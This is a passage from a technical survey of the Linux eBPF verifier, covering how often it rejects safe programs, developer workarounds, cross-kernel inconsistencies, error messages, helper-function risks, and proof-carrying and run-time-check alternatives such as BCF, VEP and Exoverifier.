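The change to circular ranges in April 2026 shows how this can go wrong. *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (Zingerman and Maguire, 2026) records that Zingerman had verified the basic operations on these ranges with a model checker, a program that searches for inputs that make code fail. But the existing state-pruning code still compared only the smallest and largest values of two ranges. For example, a 32-bit range can start at 2,147,483,632, continue to the largest possible number, wrap around to 0 and end at 16. Its smallest unsigned value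 is 0 and its largest is 4,294,967,295, so it appears to include every 32-bit number. A register with a value from 256 to 512 therefore seemed to be covered, although the range contains none of those values.

The verifier could have skipped a path based on a check that never included those values. The change was meant to describe numbers more accurately, but it had made it possible for the verifier to accept unsafe programs. Zingerman's fix, dated one day after the commit that introduced circular ranges, compares the two arcs directly.

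Developers therefore have to decide which false rejections are worth the extra code. In *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list, Yu (2026) wrote that a proposed improvement to range tracking had become less appealing once a related bug was fixed. Yu still saw reason to go ahead if the verifier was rejecting safe programs produced by the LLVM compiler, or if the change was a step towards circular ranges, which would simplify the code. Yu was much less concerned about false rejections of programs generated by a fuzzer.

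## How often safe programs are rejected, and what developers do about it

Nobody knows what share of safe eBPF programs the verifier rejects. Researchers have studied workarounds in published projects, rejections that developers reported, and questions that developers asked online. Every rejected program in one study was safe, while fewer than one in five of the rejected programs in another had correct source code. Most of that difference comes from how the researchers chose their samples.

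### Seventy-two commits

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* looks at three popular projects: Cilium, Facebook's load balancer Katran, and Aya, a library for writing eBPF programs in Rust. The researchers searched the projects' commit logs for keywords, read the results, and found 72 commits in which developers had changed a program because of a verifier problem. The researchers judged the original program safe in every case.

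| What the developers did | Count |
|---|---|
| Split the program or made it simpler | 27 |
| Steered the compiler towards code the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changed the code to help the verifier follow it | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard library routine | 1 |

The counts add up to 74, not 72, possibly because the researchers also discuss problems from two research projects, BMC and Electrode.

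The most common problem was programs exceeding one of the verifier's limits. Many of the other changes look pointless to anyone who doesn't know the verifier. For example, one program read a 32-bit number from memory and used only its upper 16 bits. The compiler optimized this to a 16-bit read, which the verifier rejected because the size didn't match. The developers added `volatile`, which makes the compiler read all 32 bits.

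One Cilium program saved a number on the stack to record whether an address was IPv4 or IPv6. When the program read the number back, the verifier misclassified it as a pointer and reported an invalid size. The developers avoided the error by using the original variable instead of the saved copy. Another Cilium program used a `goto` to share a few lines between two kinds of network policy, and the verifier then misclassified a pointer as a number. The developers had to give each path its own copy of the shared code.

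Rust's toolchain supplies standard functions for filling and copying memory, but they failed verification, so the Aya library now has its own versions that use a simple loop.

These are all large projects. In *Rex*, the final version of the same study, Jia, Qin and colleagues expect small programs such as packet filters to have fewer such problems.

### Two hundred and thirty-five rejections

Zheng and colleagues started with rejections instead of workarounds. They collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub issues and commits, and the kernel's own tests. They rebuilt the programs with a single compiler version and tried to load them into Linux 6.15.11. The verifier rejected 235 of them. The researchers dropped the others because the rejection no longer occurred, the program needed a special environment, or the source was incomplete.

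| Where the problem had to be fixed | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program's source code | 191 | 81% |
| The compiler | 18 | 8% |
| The environment | 14 | 6% |
| The verifier | 12 | 5% |

Zheng and colleagues call the first group "program bugs". The most common, with 24 cases, was using a number as an offset or length without limiting it first. Another 22 programs read from a packet without checking its length on every path, and 19 didn't check for a null pointer.

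The source code was correct in the other 44 cases, but not all of them were false rejections. Some came from a badly configured environment, which a more precise verifier can't fix. The compiler cases are less clear, because a compiler can turn correct C into unsafe bytecode, as it did with Cilium's 32-bit copy of a packet address. This leaves 12 rejections that were clearly false, or 30 if all the compiler cases are counted.

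The true number could also be higher, because Zheng and colleagues classified each rejection by where its fix was made, and developers often deal with a false rejection by changing their source code. If a developer adds a bounds check that can never fail, the original program may look as if it was missing a necessary check. Cilium's problem with the saved address type could be counted as a program bug for the same reason.

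### Why the figures are so far apart

A developer who forgets a null check will usually notice when the program fails to load and add the check before committing the code, so the mistake never appears in the project's history. Verifier workarounds are more likely to appear there, because they often deal with a program that stopped loading after an edit, a compiler update or a move to another kernel. The Rex researchers were also looking specifically for workarounds, so it isn't surprising that they found safe programs.

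The sample of 235 rejections, by contrast, is biased toward correct rejections. Stack Overflow attracts beginners, who make more ordinary mistakes. The kernel's tests include many deliberately unsafe programs to check that the verifier rejects them. Loading every program into a recent kernel also excludes false rejections that kernel developers have since fixed.

Neither study can give the rate that would matter most to someone about to write an eBPF program:

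false-rejection rate = safe programs rejected / all safe programs submitted

Both studies leave out the safe programs that loaded without trouble. The false rejection rate would be 12 percent if the 12 verifier cases came from 100 safe programs, but 0.012 percent if they came from 100,000. It's also unclear what should count as one program. A developer may try nine versions of a function before the tenth loads, which could count as one rejected program or nine.

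In *An Empirical Study on the Challenges of eBPF Application Development*, Deokar, Men and colleagues (2024) used a text classifier to sort 743 Stack Overflow questions about BPF by topic. Verifier messages and error handling formed one topic. Others included maps, tools, performance and integration with the kernel. Outdated documentation caused some of the problems with tools. About 44 percent of questions concerned either XDP, the hook in the network driver, or kprobes, which trace kernel functions. Questions about other hooks took much longer to resolve, and a few users resolved most of the problems.

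Deokar and colleagues found that the verifier is one of several obstacles for eBPF developers. They didn't test whether the programs in these questions were safe, so their study can't show how often the verifier rejects safe ones.

### Programs that never reach a test suite

Counting how many programs the verifier rejects in a large collection of real ones would tend to understate how often it rejects safe programs, because the programs in such collections usually load already. For example, Vishwanathan and colleagues tested 71 Cilium programs built with different options, and Cilium's developers had been changing their code for years to get them all accepted.

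Such a collection can't show what a more precise verifier would make possible. If Cilium's developers split a program in two to get it accepted, the collection contains the two halves rather than the original program, and it has no trace of any features they gave up on.

Developers never try to write some programs in eBPF. APNIC's *Demystifying performance of eBPF network applications* (2026) explains that network functions such as packet forwarding can run entirely in eBPF, but general networked applications are much less feasible. This is partly because of the limits on loops and complexity. But eBPF programs that handle network traffic also can't wait for a file or a message from another service, so even a perfect verifier wouldn't make all of these applications possible.

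### How one cache became seven programs

BMC (Ghigoff and colleagues, 2021) shows what developers can achieve under these restrictions and what they have to give up. It speeds up Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory and sends it to other programs on request. BMC puts a smaller cache in front of Memcached, inside the kernel. If BMC has the requested data, it answers from the network driver, and the request never reaches Memcached. Otherwise, the request continues to Memcached as usual.

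The design needs only two eBPF programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets. To stay within the verifier's limits, the developers split them into seven, linked by tail calls. The main difficulty was that BMC goes through keys and values one byte at a time, and the verifier had to follow every iteration. Two of the seven programs show how much difference this makes:

| Program | Length in instructions | Instructions processed by the verifier |
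|---|---|---|
| `hash_keys`, which loops over each key | 142 | 788,000 |
| `prepare_packet` | 178 | 181 |

`hash_keys` is the shorter program, but it uses almost four-fifths of the million-instruction budget, leaving little room to combine it with anything else that loops over a packet.

Because splitting the programs wasn't enough, the developers also limited keys to 250 bytes and values to 1,000 bytes. They found these limits by experiment. The key limit has no practical effect because Memcached doesn't accept longer keys. The value limit excludes about 5 percent of the values in a Facebook workload that Ghigoff and colleagues cite. Memcached still handles requests for these values, so users get a slower answer instead of an error.

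A tail call makes it awkward to pass information to the next program, so BMC stores its intermediate results in maps. BMC also reserves enough space in every cache entry for the largest allowed value, so a 100-byte value leaves about 900 bytes unused. Ghigoff and colleagues accepted this waste because fixed memory sizes made it possible to verify the programs.

The Rex researchers later rewrote BMC in Rust for their own system, which doesn't use the verifier. Their version took 326 lines, compared with 513 lines of C in the original. Rust's built-in tools for searching through data may explain some of the difference. The researchers argue that the verifier is the real cause, because the same Rust code would fail verification if compiled for eBPF. But a second version of a program is often tidier than the first, so the comparison probably overstates how much code the verifier adds.

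The split had little effect on speed. With eight processor cores, the Rust version handled 1.98 million requests per second and the eBPF version 1.92 million, while Memcached alone handled 365,000. Satisfying the verifier mainly made the code harder to write and maintain.

BMC was still a success. *BMC* reports throughput up to 18 times that of ordinary Memcached and up to 6 times that of a version optimized for several cores. But BMC could leave difficult requests to Memcached. Cilium's developers had no such fallback when they had to limit the number of IPv6 headers their program could skip. BMC dates from Linux 5.3, before `bpf_loop` and iterators existed, so its developers might need fewer programs today.

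### Passing on every kernel

A program that loads on one version of Linux may fail to load on another. Companies that sell eBPF software often can't choose which kernel their customers run, and even a company with its own servers may run several versions at once. Daniel Xu, a kernel developer who spoke at a 2025 conference that Alden covered, had "a bunch" of different verifiers in production and wanted to reduce them to two or three.

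Each additional kernel a developer supports can make the restrictions worse. Suppose two kernels' verifiers each reject 5 out of 100 safe programs. If they reject the same 5, 95 programs will load on both kernels. If they reject 5 entirely different programs each, only 90 will. A developer who supports both kernels has to work around the false rejections of both verifiers, including any that kernel developers fixed long ago in newer versions.

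The verifier rejected a correct memory access in a Cilium program because of a bug in how it handled constant offsets from the context pointer. A fix existed, but some of the kernels that Cilium supported didn't have it. The Rex paper describes how Cilium's developers rewrote the access so that the program would load on all of them.

Fixes reach older kernels, but not reliably. Maintainers of long-term versions copy patches from the current kernel, and these may not work with older code. Maintainers may also copy a fix without the new test for the bug. At the same conference, Shung-Hsi Yu said the people who test these versions don't systematically test BPF. Yu proposed adding the long-term kernels to BPF's automatic tests, starting with version 6.12.

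Xu wanted to separate the verifier from the rest of the kernel so that users could update it on its own. Xu found at least 73 bug fixes between Linux 6.3 and 6.13 in commits that changed only the verifier's main source file. A Linux kernel patch series from April 2025 began the separation by keeping a copy of the verifier for each release outside the kernel's source code.

Other developers weren't sure that this would help much. Borkmann asked whether missing kernel functions were a bigger problem for people who support several kernel versions. Xu replied that those are fairly easy to deal with, since a function is either present or not. Others pointed out that users often have to wait for a new kernel anyway to get the functions they need.

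For now, developers have to test their programs on many kernels. In a comment on Alden's article, the developer kxxt described testing a tracing tool on three long-term kernel versions, the latest stable version and the latest test version. The tests checked only whether the program loads, but they had still caught a new bug in the 6.6 series.

### Working out what went wrong

When the verifier rejects a program, the developer has to find out whether the program has a bug or the verifier has rejected safe code. The error messages often make this difficult. Of the 235 rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced, 47 percent returned the error code EINVAL, which only means "invalid argument". The verifier's log gives more detail, but the same message can have many causes. The most common message, which reports an invalid memory access through a "scalar" (an ordinary number), appeared in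 28 cases with nine different causes.

Part of the problem is that the message describes the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier, for instance where the program overwrote a pointer or the compiler changed how the pointer was stored. The log also describes registers, which don't appear in the C code.

Rizza, Sisto and Valenza (2026), in *Improving error messages for eBPF programs*, counted 540 places where the verifier in Linux 6.8 prints a message. They selected 111 of these messages relevant to C programmers and built a tool, Pretty Verifier, to explain them. The tool found the right place in the source code in 84 percent of more than 400 tests. They had trouble finding enough rejected programs for the tests, so they used a fuzzer to generate broken ones.

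Linux itself now gives better explanations for some errors. Dwivedi redesigned many of the messages, and the change entered the main kernel on August 20, 2026, according to *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* (2026). In one of Dwivedi's examples, a program gets a packet pointer, checks its range, calls a function that may move the packet, and then writes through the old pointer. The previous message was:

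```
R7 invalid mem access 'scalar'
```

The new report points to the line with the bad write and to the function call that made the pointer invalid. It also suggests fetching the pointer again and repeating the check.

Dwivedi's new messages should save time when the program really has a bug. When the rejection is false, the report can show where the verifier lost track of a value, but the developer still has to work out that the original code was safe. The suggested fix may be an unnecessary check, though adding it is often the quickest way to get the program accepted. Dwivedi also left reports about the verifier's limits for later, so the new messages don't yet help with the most common problem in the Rex study.

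### Moving the work into the kernel

Another solution is to do the difficult part in a helper function. The verifier doesn't check the helper's code, so the helper can contain loops and calculations that would be hard to get accepted in an eBPF program. The Rex paper lists `bpf_strtol`, which converts text to a number, and `bpf_strncmp`, which compares two strings, as helpers that exist because of the verifier's restrictions. Both do simple jobs that C programmers would normally leave to the standard library.

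When developers can't express something in a verified eBPF program, they add unverified helper functions to the kernel. Jia and colleagues argued in 2023 that this undermines the purpose of verification, because any eBPF program allowed to call a helper can trigger its bugs. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and the number was growing by about 50 every two years. More than a third of them could call at least 500 other kernel functions, directly or indirectly.

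To show the danger, the researchers wrote an eBPF program that passed the verifier and crashed the kernel. It called a helper named `bpf_sys_bpf`, which gives eBPF programs access to part of the `bpf` system call. The program passed the helper a valid pointer to a data structure that contained a null pointer. The verifier didn't check the structure's contents, and the helper tried to use the null pointer. The same bug let an attacker read any part of kernel memory.

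Jia and colleagues searched the kernel's commit log for security-related bugs that developers had fixed in 2021 and 2022. They found 18 in helpers and 22 in the verifier. The types of bug were different too:

| Type of bug | In helpers | In the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a null pointer | 6 | 1 |
| Access outside a memory region | 1 | 6 |
| Leak of a kernel address | 0 | 5 |
| Other | 11 | 10 |

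These figures show that helpers are a source of risk, but not how much of that risk comes from the verifier's restrictions. Many helpers would exist even with a more precise verifier. A program needs a helper to identify the running process, for example. `bpf_sys_bpf` would also still be needed, because it provides access to a kernel service.

The argument is stronger for functions like `bpf_strncmp`. If a string comparison written inside an eBPF program contains an unsafe memory access, the verifier should catch it before the program runs, but it won't catch the same mistake in a helper, which could then crash the kernel. A shared helper still has some advantages, since kernel developers review it and every program benefits when they fix a bug.

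## Letting the author supply a proof

When a difficult computation is moved into a helper function, the verifier no longer checks it. Developers could keep the computation in the eBPF program if they also sent the kernel a proof that the program is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) and tested it on packet filters. The kernel publishes its safety rules, and whoever submits a program includes a certificate, which is a machine-checkable proof that the program obeys them.

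The idea relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which applies a fixed rule to earlier results, such as concluding A from "A and B". A proof checker confirms that every step follows its rule and that the last step states the property the kernel requires.

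The kernel therefore doesn't have to trust the author, the compiler or the software that found the proof. If the safety rules and the checker are correct, an unsafe program has no valid proof, and the checker rejects a forged one at the first step that breaks a rule. Precision can improve without loss of soundness. The software that looks for proofs can run for minutes, use gigabytes of memory and contain bugs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof it produces.

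### BCF: a proof for the check that failed

BCF (eBPF Certificate Framework) keeps the existing verifier and uses proofs only where that verifier cannot show that a program is safe. Sun posted kernel patches for it in November 2025, and the paper on BCF won a best paper award at SOSP, an operating-systems conference.

Sun demonstrates BCF on the shift-and-mask program, which the verifier normally rejects because of a bad instruction on a branch that can never run. With BCF, the verifier first works backwards from the failed check to find the part of the path that matters. It then goes through that part again and writes each calculation down as a formula, with `sym` standing for the random number that the program starts with:

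| Instruction | What BCF records |
|---|---|
| `w1 = w0` | w1 = sym |
| `w1 s>>= 31` | w1 = sym s>> 31 |
| `w1 &= -134` | w1 = (sym s>> 31) & −134 |
| `if w1 s> -1`, no jump | w1 ≤ −1 |
| `if w1 != -136`, no jump | w1 = −136 |

Unlike the verifier's ranges, these formulas lose nothing, because the kernel only records the calculations and doesn't try to work them out. If t stands for (sym s>> 31) & −134, the program can reach the bad instruction only if

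t ≤ −1 and t = −136.

The kernel sends this condition to user space and pauses the analysis. It keeps the unfinished state behind a file descriptor, a handle that lets the loader resume the analysis later. The loader passes the condition to a solver called cvc5, which proves that no value of `sym` satisfies both parts.

A person can prove this in one line, since t is always −134 or 0. The solver's proof takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes because each step may apply only one of the checker's small rules.

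The loader then submits the proof. The kernel checks all 715 steps and compares the conclusion with the condition it derived from the bytecode, so a valid proof of an irrelevant fact would not help an attacker. The kernel then abandons the impossible branch, resumes the analysis with the branches still in its queue, and accepts the program after processing ten instructions.

A proof can also tighten the range of a pointer or a size. For the program that stores two call stacks in one buffer, the solver would only have to prove that the offset plus the length of the second write never exceeds the buffer's size.

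The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, while solvers can have more than 500,000. The checker supports 50 rules, 33 of which concern logical operations such as "and" and "not". In theory, two rules would be enough, and the others make proofs shorter. One of the two translates operations on numbers into operations on single bits. The other, resolution, derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C".

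Sun argues that the checker is easier to maintain than the verifier because its rules are independent, so a developer can add one without understanding the others. But a single rule that allows a false conclusion could let an attacker prove that an unsafe program is safe.

### What the 512 programs were

Sun tested BCF on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and 403 of them (79 percent) passed. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took about 3 seconds to check. That is slow, since the verifier can process a million instructions in a tenth of a second. But the delay would hardly matter for a program that an administrator loads once and runs for weeks.

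Starovoitov asked how the 512 differed from the about 1,500 object files, or compiled programs, in Sun's online collection. Many of the failures he had looked at were similar, and he also asked what gaps in the verifier Sun had found beyond the three examples in the paper.

Sun replied that the collection held 1,588 files before duplicates were removed. Many came from the same source code, compiled with different compilers and settings. Sun treated two files as different if the verifier processed a different number of instructions or states for them. The 512 remaining files therefore represent different runs of the verifier, and must come from a smaller number of source programs. If Sun compiled a program in ten ways, a single verifier weakness that affects it can be counted up to ten times.

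Sun acknowledged that many cases had similar causes and attributed this to how they were collected. Sorting all the failures by cause was difficult, so Sun offered a rough list of error messages instead. The 79 percent figure shows that BCF can handle many compiled variants that the verifier rejects, but it is a poor guide to how many developers BCF would help.

One of the reply's new examples is a program that counts system calls. R8 holds a 64-bit number, and the program continues only if the lower 32 bits are at most 499. Much later, it keeps only the lowest 9 bits of R8 and uses them as an offset into a 501-byte map value. The offset can't be more than 499, so the access is safe. But the program compares a shifted copy of R8, and the verifier doesn't apply the result to R8 itself, so it calculates a maximum offset of 511 and rejects the program.

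Another example comes from Calico, a networking system for containers. One of its programs tests whether a number from 0 to 255 equals 6, and sets a pointer to zero if it doesn't. It later tests the same number and uses the pointer only if the number is 6. The verifier can't record "anything from 0 to 255 except 6" as a range, so it follows an impossible path on which the number is first not 6 and then 6. Sun suggests splitting the state at the first test, with one state for numbers below 6 and one for those above, but this would give the verifier more states to explore.

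For a second Calico program, Sun worked out the argument by hand and invited readers to point out mistakes. The program subtracts 4 from a number between 0 and 255 and continues only if the result is at least 2. Sun concludes that the number must be at least 6, so a later branch for 0 can never run. This is a mistake because the comparison is unsigned. If the number is 0, the subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,292 and the program continues. Unless something earlier in the program rules out 0, the branch can run. A correct solver would find this counterexample and produce no proof, and the kernel would still reject the program. Some of the 109 programs that BCF could not rescue may also be unsafe in their compiled form, even if their source code is correct.

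BCF also does little for programs that exceed the instruction limit, since the verifier still follows paths one at a time. One of the patches even skips pruning for the states that led up to a failed check, presumably because the proof covers only that path.

Linux has not adopted BCF. Sun posted the 17 patches as a request for comments and planned three more sets. As Sun explains in *[PATCH RFC 02/17] bpf*, the checker in the first set is only a framework, and the functions that apply the proof rules are still placeholders. Starovoitov described the message with the questions as "not a review yet". In 2026, Fink's *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* still described a Linux verifier that both finds and checks its proofs inside the kernel.

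### Moving the whole search out of the kernel

BCF relies on the existing verifier for most of the work, while an earlier design, Exoverifier, would replace it. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) proposed Exoverifier in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*. The kernel's part would consist of a specification of what makes a program safe and a checker for proofs written in the logic of Lean, a theorem prover. That part would stay fixed, and any further improvements would happen in user space.

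Exoverifier's developers were working on two automatic ways to find proofs. One imitates the current verifier by tracking ranges and known bits, while the other turns the program into Boolean formulas for a solver. Users could choose either one, or write a third, without asking kernel developers to accept it. The design also improves security. A mistake in range tracking can make today's verifier accept an unsafe program, but the same mistake in Exoverifier's imitation would only lead to an invalid proof.

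Hamza, Zavalía and colleagues (2025) use types as certificates in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*. Their tool, VeRefine, works out a type for each register and memory cell at each point in the program. A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type, so a register's type may be "a packet pointer s bytes from the beginning, where s is between 0 and 4". Once a user-space tool has found the types, a simpler checker could confirm them in time proportional to the length of the program.

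Naming the unknown number preserves relationships between registers, which are lost when each register has only its own range. Suppose R1 has the type above. The program sets R3 to R1 + 8, confirms that R3 is not past the end of the packet, and reads 8 bytes at R1.

| What the analysis records | After the comparison | 8-byte read at R1 |
|---|---|---|
| R3 is 8 to 12 bytes from the beginning | the packet has at least 8 bytes | rejected, may need 12 bytes |
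| R3 is s + 8 bytes from the beginning | the packet has at least s + 8 bytes | accepted |

On 420 programs, VeRefine verified about as many as PREVAIL in a fraction of the time. But it rules out only two kinds of safety violation, access outside a memory region and leaks of sensitive data such as kernel addresses. It doesn't prove that a program terminates, for instance.

VeRefine also rejects some safe programs. Hamza and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a helper function to copy two bytes from elsewhere in memory and later uses them in a map lookup. VeRefine rejects the program because it requires a known number there. A developer can follow the types back from the lookup to the helper call and see where the value became unknown. Still, a proof system accepts a safe program only if a person or a tool can find the proof.

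### Asking the programmer

In *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the programmer helps to prove that a program is safe by adding annotations to its C code. A verifier in user space uses these annotations and a solver to produce the proofs. A special compiler then translates the code, annotations and proofs together into bytecode. Finally, a small checker in the kernel confirms the proofs in the bytecode without using a solver.

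Wu and colleagues include a string comparison among their examples. Its loop works roughly like this:

```c
/*@ Inv i <= n0 && i <= n1 */
while (a[i] == b[i] && a[i] != 0)
        i++;
```

The first line is a loop invariant, a statement that must be true at the start of every pass. `n0` and `n1` are the positions of a zero byte in each string. The loop never goes past either of them, so both reads stay inside the strings. The Linux verifier can't follow this loop to an exit because nothing in the code gives a maximum length. VEP doesn't require a maximum length, but it requires a proof wherever the function is called that both strings contain a zero byte.

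The compiler has to adapt the annotations as it translates the program. For example, it may put two pointers in the same register because the program no longer needs them. An annotation that the pointers differ would then compare the register with itself and become false. VEP's compiler instead writes that two different values existed, without specifying their locations. Because each optimization may require changes like this, Wu and colleagues have included only a few so far, which may make the bytecode less efficient.

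They tested VEP on 31 safe programs:

| Programs | Accepted by Linux 5.15 | Accepted by PREVAIL | Accepted by VEP | Lines of C | Lines of annotation | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Linux samples | 9 | 10 | 10 | 618 | 76 | 64,840 |
| 10 PREVAIL samples | 6 | 8 | 10 | 252 | 49 | 41,931 |
| 10 string functions | 3 | 1 | 10 | 321 | 112 | 56,117 |
| 1 filter with string keys | 0 | 0 | 1 | 63 | 17 | 5,819 |

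All three systems also rejected ten unsafe programs. The last program in the table chooses a server by looking up a text key. Cilium currently uses a separate proxy for this kind of job.

Wu and colleagues wrote annotations for these programs until they passed, which makes the perfect score less surprising. Linux 5.15 also predates `bpf_loop`, iterators and `may_goto`, so a programmer with a newer kernel could rewrite some of the rejected string functions so that its verifier accepts them. But the results show that a modest number of annotations, about one line for every five lines of C, can be enough. The kernel's part took 2.6 to 8.4 milliseconds on average for the three groups of ten, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 milliseconds for the Linux verifier.

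Wu and colleagues claim that every correct eBPF program has annotations that would let it pass verification. This doesn't conflict with the halting problem, because they don't promise an algorithm for finding them. The resulting proof might be far too long to use.

VEP is deliberately stricter than the Linux verifier in one respect. It rejects incorrect C code even when the compiled bytecode happens to be safe. In one example, a C function calls a helper to write 20 bytes into a 1-byte array. If the function also declares a second, 20-byte array, the compiler may place it so that the extra bytes land there harmlessly. Linux 5.10 accepted this program, but VEP rejects it.

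### What a loop certificate must establish

Fink and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich are working on a more restricted kind of certificate. A program in user space looks for the invariants automatically, and the kernel checks them with a fixed set of rules designed for eBPF. Fink gives the example of an invariant that connects a loop counter, a packet pointer and `data_end`. A loop of this kind could look as follows, with `n` a 16-bit number:

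```c
if (data + n > data_end)
        return XDP_PASS;
p = data;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        sum += *p;
        p++;
}
```

A suitable invariant is

p = data + i, 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and data + n ≤ data_end.

The checker must confirm that the invariant holds on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it justifies every memory access. On entry, `i` is 0, `p` equals `data`, and the comparison before the loop has established that the packet contains n bytes. The loop condition guarantees i < n at the start of each pass, so `i` is still at most n after it increases by 1, and `p` still equals data + i because both increase by the same amount. The read is within bounds because i < n implies that p + 1 = data + i + 1 is at most data + n, so it is not past `data_end`.

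An invariant that fails any of these tests is useless, even if it passes the other two:

| Claimed invariant | Holds on entry | Preserved by each pass | Justifies the read |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≥ data | yes | yes | no |
| p = data, and data + n ≤ data_end | yes | no | yes |
| p = data + i, 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and data + n + 8 ≤ data_end | no | yes | yes |
| p = data + i, 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and data + n ≤ data_end | yes | yes | yes |

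The checker goes through the loop body once, whether the loop runs ten times or 65,535 times. It doesn't have to discover the invariant, and it doesn't matter how user space found it. These tests don't prove that the loop ends. That requires a separate argument, which here is that n − i falls by 1 on each pass and the loop stops when n − i reaches zero.

Sun has outlined a similar extension to BCF, in which user space would supply a list of the possible states at the start of each loop and at each point where paths meet. The kernel would check each stretch of code once for each of these states and confirm that the resulting states were also on the list. This would avoid the repeated exploration that uses up the instruction budget, but Sun leaves it for future work.

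The Munich group has a prototype that works for a subset of eBPF programs. In its early experiments, checking certificates worked particularly well for larger programs, where the Linux verifier has to explore many paths or loop iterations. Fink calls the results preliminary. Developers could also use the tool to find out why a proof failed. If the solver finds input values that break a rule, the program has a bug, but if the proof is only missing an invariant, the program may well be safe.

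### The costs of a proof

The systems divide the work differently:

| System | What the kernel receives | Who or what finds it | What the kernel has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoverifier | a proof for the whole program | automatic tools | specification and Lean checker |
| BCF | proofs for individual failed checks | solver | existing verifier, formula tracking and checker |
| VEP | annotated bytecode with proofs | programmer and solver | checker and specifications of helpers |
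| VeRefine | types for registers and memory | type inference | type checker |
| Munich prototype | invariants and proof steps | automatic analysis and solver | checker and safety policy |

Annotations are easiest to justify when the programmer would otherwise have to split a program into seven pieces. For a short packet filter, learning VEP's annotation language could take longer than satisfying the Linux verifier. Wu and colleagues compare the skill needed to writing preconditions for functions, but many C programmers have never done that. Nelson and colleagues describe automatic proof tools for Exoverifier, while Wu and colleagues write that its users need to know eBPF bytecode and theorem provers to write specifications. Both accounts may be right if the automatic tools handle only the easier programs.

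Compilers could supply part of the proof. Fink notes that they may already discover loop invariants while optimizing a program, but don't normally pass these to the kernel. Language models are another possibility. He, Li and colleagues already use them to search for proofs about systems software (*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*).

Writing down what the proof has to establish is harder. The verifier's code currently defines what counts as a safe eBPF program, and it changes with almost every kernel release. A proof checker needs an explicit safety policy that covers every instruction, helper function, context and kernel resource. Fink calls this a central design problem and asks kernel developers whether a maintainable policy is possible. Exoverifier's plan to freeze the kernel side would have the same problem, because a new helper needs a new specification.

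In VEP, the specification of the helper `bpf_sk_lookup_udp`, which finds a network socket, adds that socket to the resources the program holds. The specification of `bpf_sk_release` requires a non-null socket and removes it from those resources. If the program doesn't release the socket, the proof fails. Wu and colleagues wrote specifications for most helpers from the official eBPF documentation. They count only the checker as VEP's trusted base, but a mistake in a specification would be just as dangerous as one in the checker. Jia and colleagues crashed the kernel through `bpf_sys_bpf` with a null pointer inside an otherwise valid structure. If the helper's specification didn't mention that pointer, a program with a correct proof could still crash the kernel.

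Certificates can also be large. VEP's 31 safe programs have 1,254 lines of C and about 169,000 lines of proof, or roughly 135 lines of proof per line of C. Checking takes time proportional to the length of the proof, and a short proof doesn't always exist. Proving that a program can't break a rule may require covering a great many cases. For some formulas, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

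A hostile user could submit an enormous certificate to keep the kernel busy. The Munich design therefore limits the structure of a certificate and the work the kernel will do to check it. These limits resemble the instruction budget, and the kernel would still reject a safe program whose proof is too long.

BCF's proof conditions depend on where a particular kernel's verifier fails to establish safety, so the developer can't prepare one set of proofs for all kernels. The machine that loads the program needs access to a solver, or to saved proofs that match its kernel.

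BCF also makes the trusted base larger, because the kernel keeps the whole verifier and adds the 5,000-line checker and the code that records formulas. If the recording code got an instruction wrong, the solver could give a valid proof of the wrong condition. The other designs could eventually make the trusted base smaller by replacing the verifier. But Linux would have to keep loading existing programs that have no certificates, so the old verifier would probably remain in the kernel for years. During that time, a bug in either the verifier or the new checker could let an unsafe program through.

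## Replacing rejection with checks at run time

When the verifier can't prove a fact, the kernel can test it while the program runs, and stop or correct the program if the test fails. This removes the need for a proof, but the program may stop partway through its work.

Sun's example of a program that counts system calls shows how little this can cost. The program reads from a 501-byte map value at an offset that never exceeds 499, but the verifier calculates a maximum of 511 and rejects it. One comparison before a single-byte read fixes this:

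```c
if (off > 500)
        return 0;
```

The verifier can now prove that the offset is at most 500, so it accepts the read. The program never takes the early exit, so it behaves as before. But if the programmer has made a mistake and the offset can reach 505, the verifier still accepts the program, and the mistake appears only when a run ends early, perhaps months later on a customer's server.

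Developers already add run-time checks by hand. This doesn't always work, because an optimizing compiler may delete a check that it determines can never fail. KFlex and ePass, two research systems, avoid this problem by adding checks after compilation. A third, Rex, replaces the verifier with a safe programming language that has its own run-time checks.

### Why a program can't simply stop

Suppose a program finds a network socket, takes a lock and updates a counter:

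```c
sk = bpf_sk_lookup_udp(ctx, &tuple, size, 0, 0);
if (!sk)
        return XDP_PASS;
bpf_spin_lock(&entry->lock);
entry->count[i]++;
bpf_spin_unlock(&entry->lock);
bpf_sk_release(sk);
```

If a run-time check finds that `i` is too large and the program just ends there, the lock stays locked, and any other program that needs it waits forever. The kernel also can't free the socket, because its records show that someone is still using it. What has to happen first depends on where the program stops:

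| Where the program stops | What it holds | Cleanup needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lookup | nothing | none |
| Between the lookup and the lock | the socket | release the socket |
| At the counter update | the socket and the lock | unlock, then release the socket |

The Linux function `bpf_throw` ends a BPF program early. *Exceptions in BPF* (Corbet, 2023) explains that it unwinds the program's entire call stack. If the main function calls `f`, `f` calls `g`, and `g` calls `bpf_throw`, the kernel discards all three functions' stack frames and returns to the code that started the program. According to the Linux kernel commit that added `bpf_throw`, programmers can use it to assert conditions that the verifier can't detect. The program can't catch the exception and continue, but it can register a function that sets the return value.

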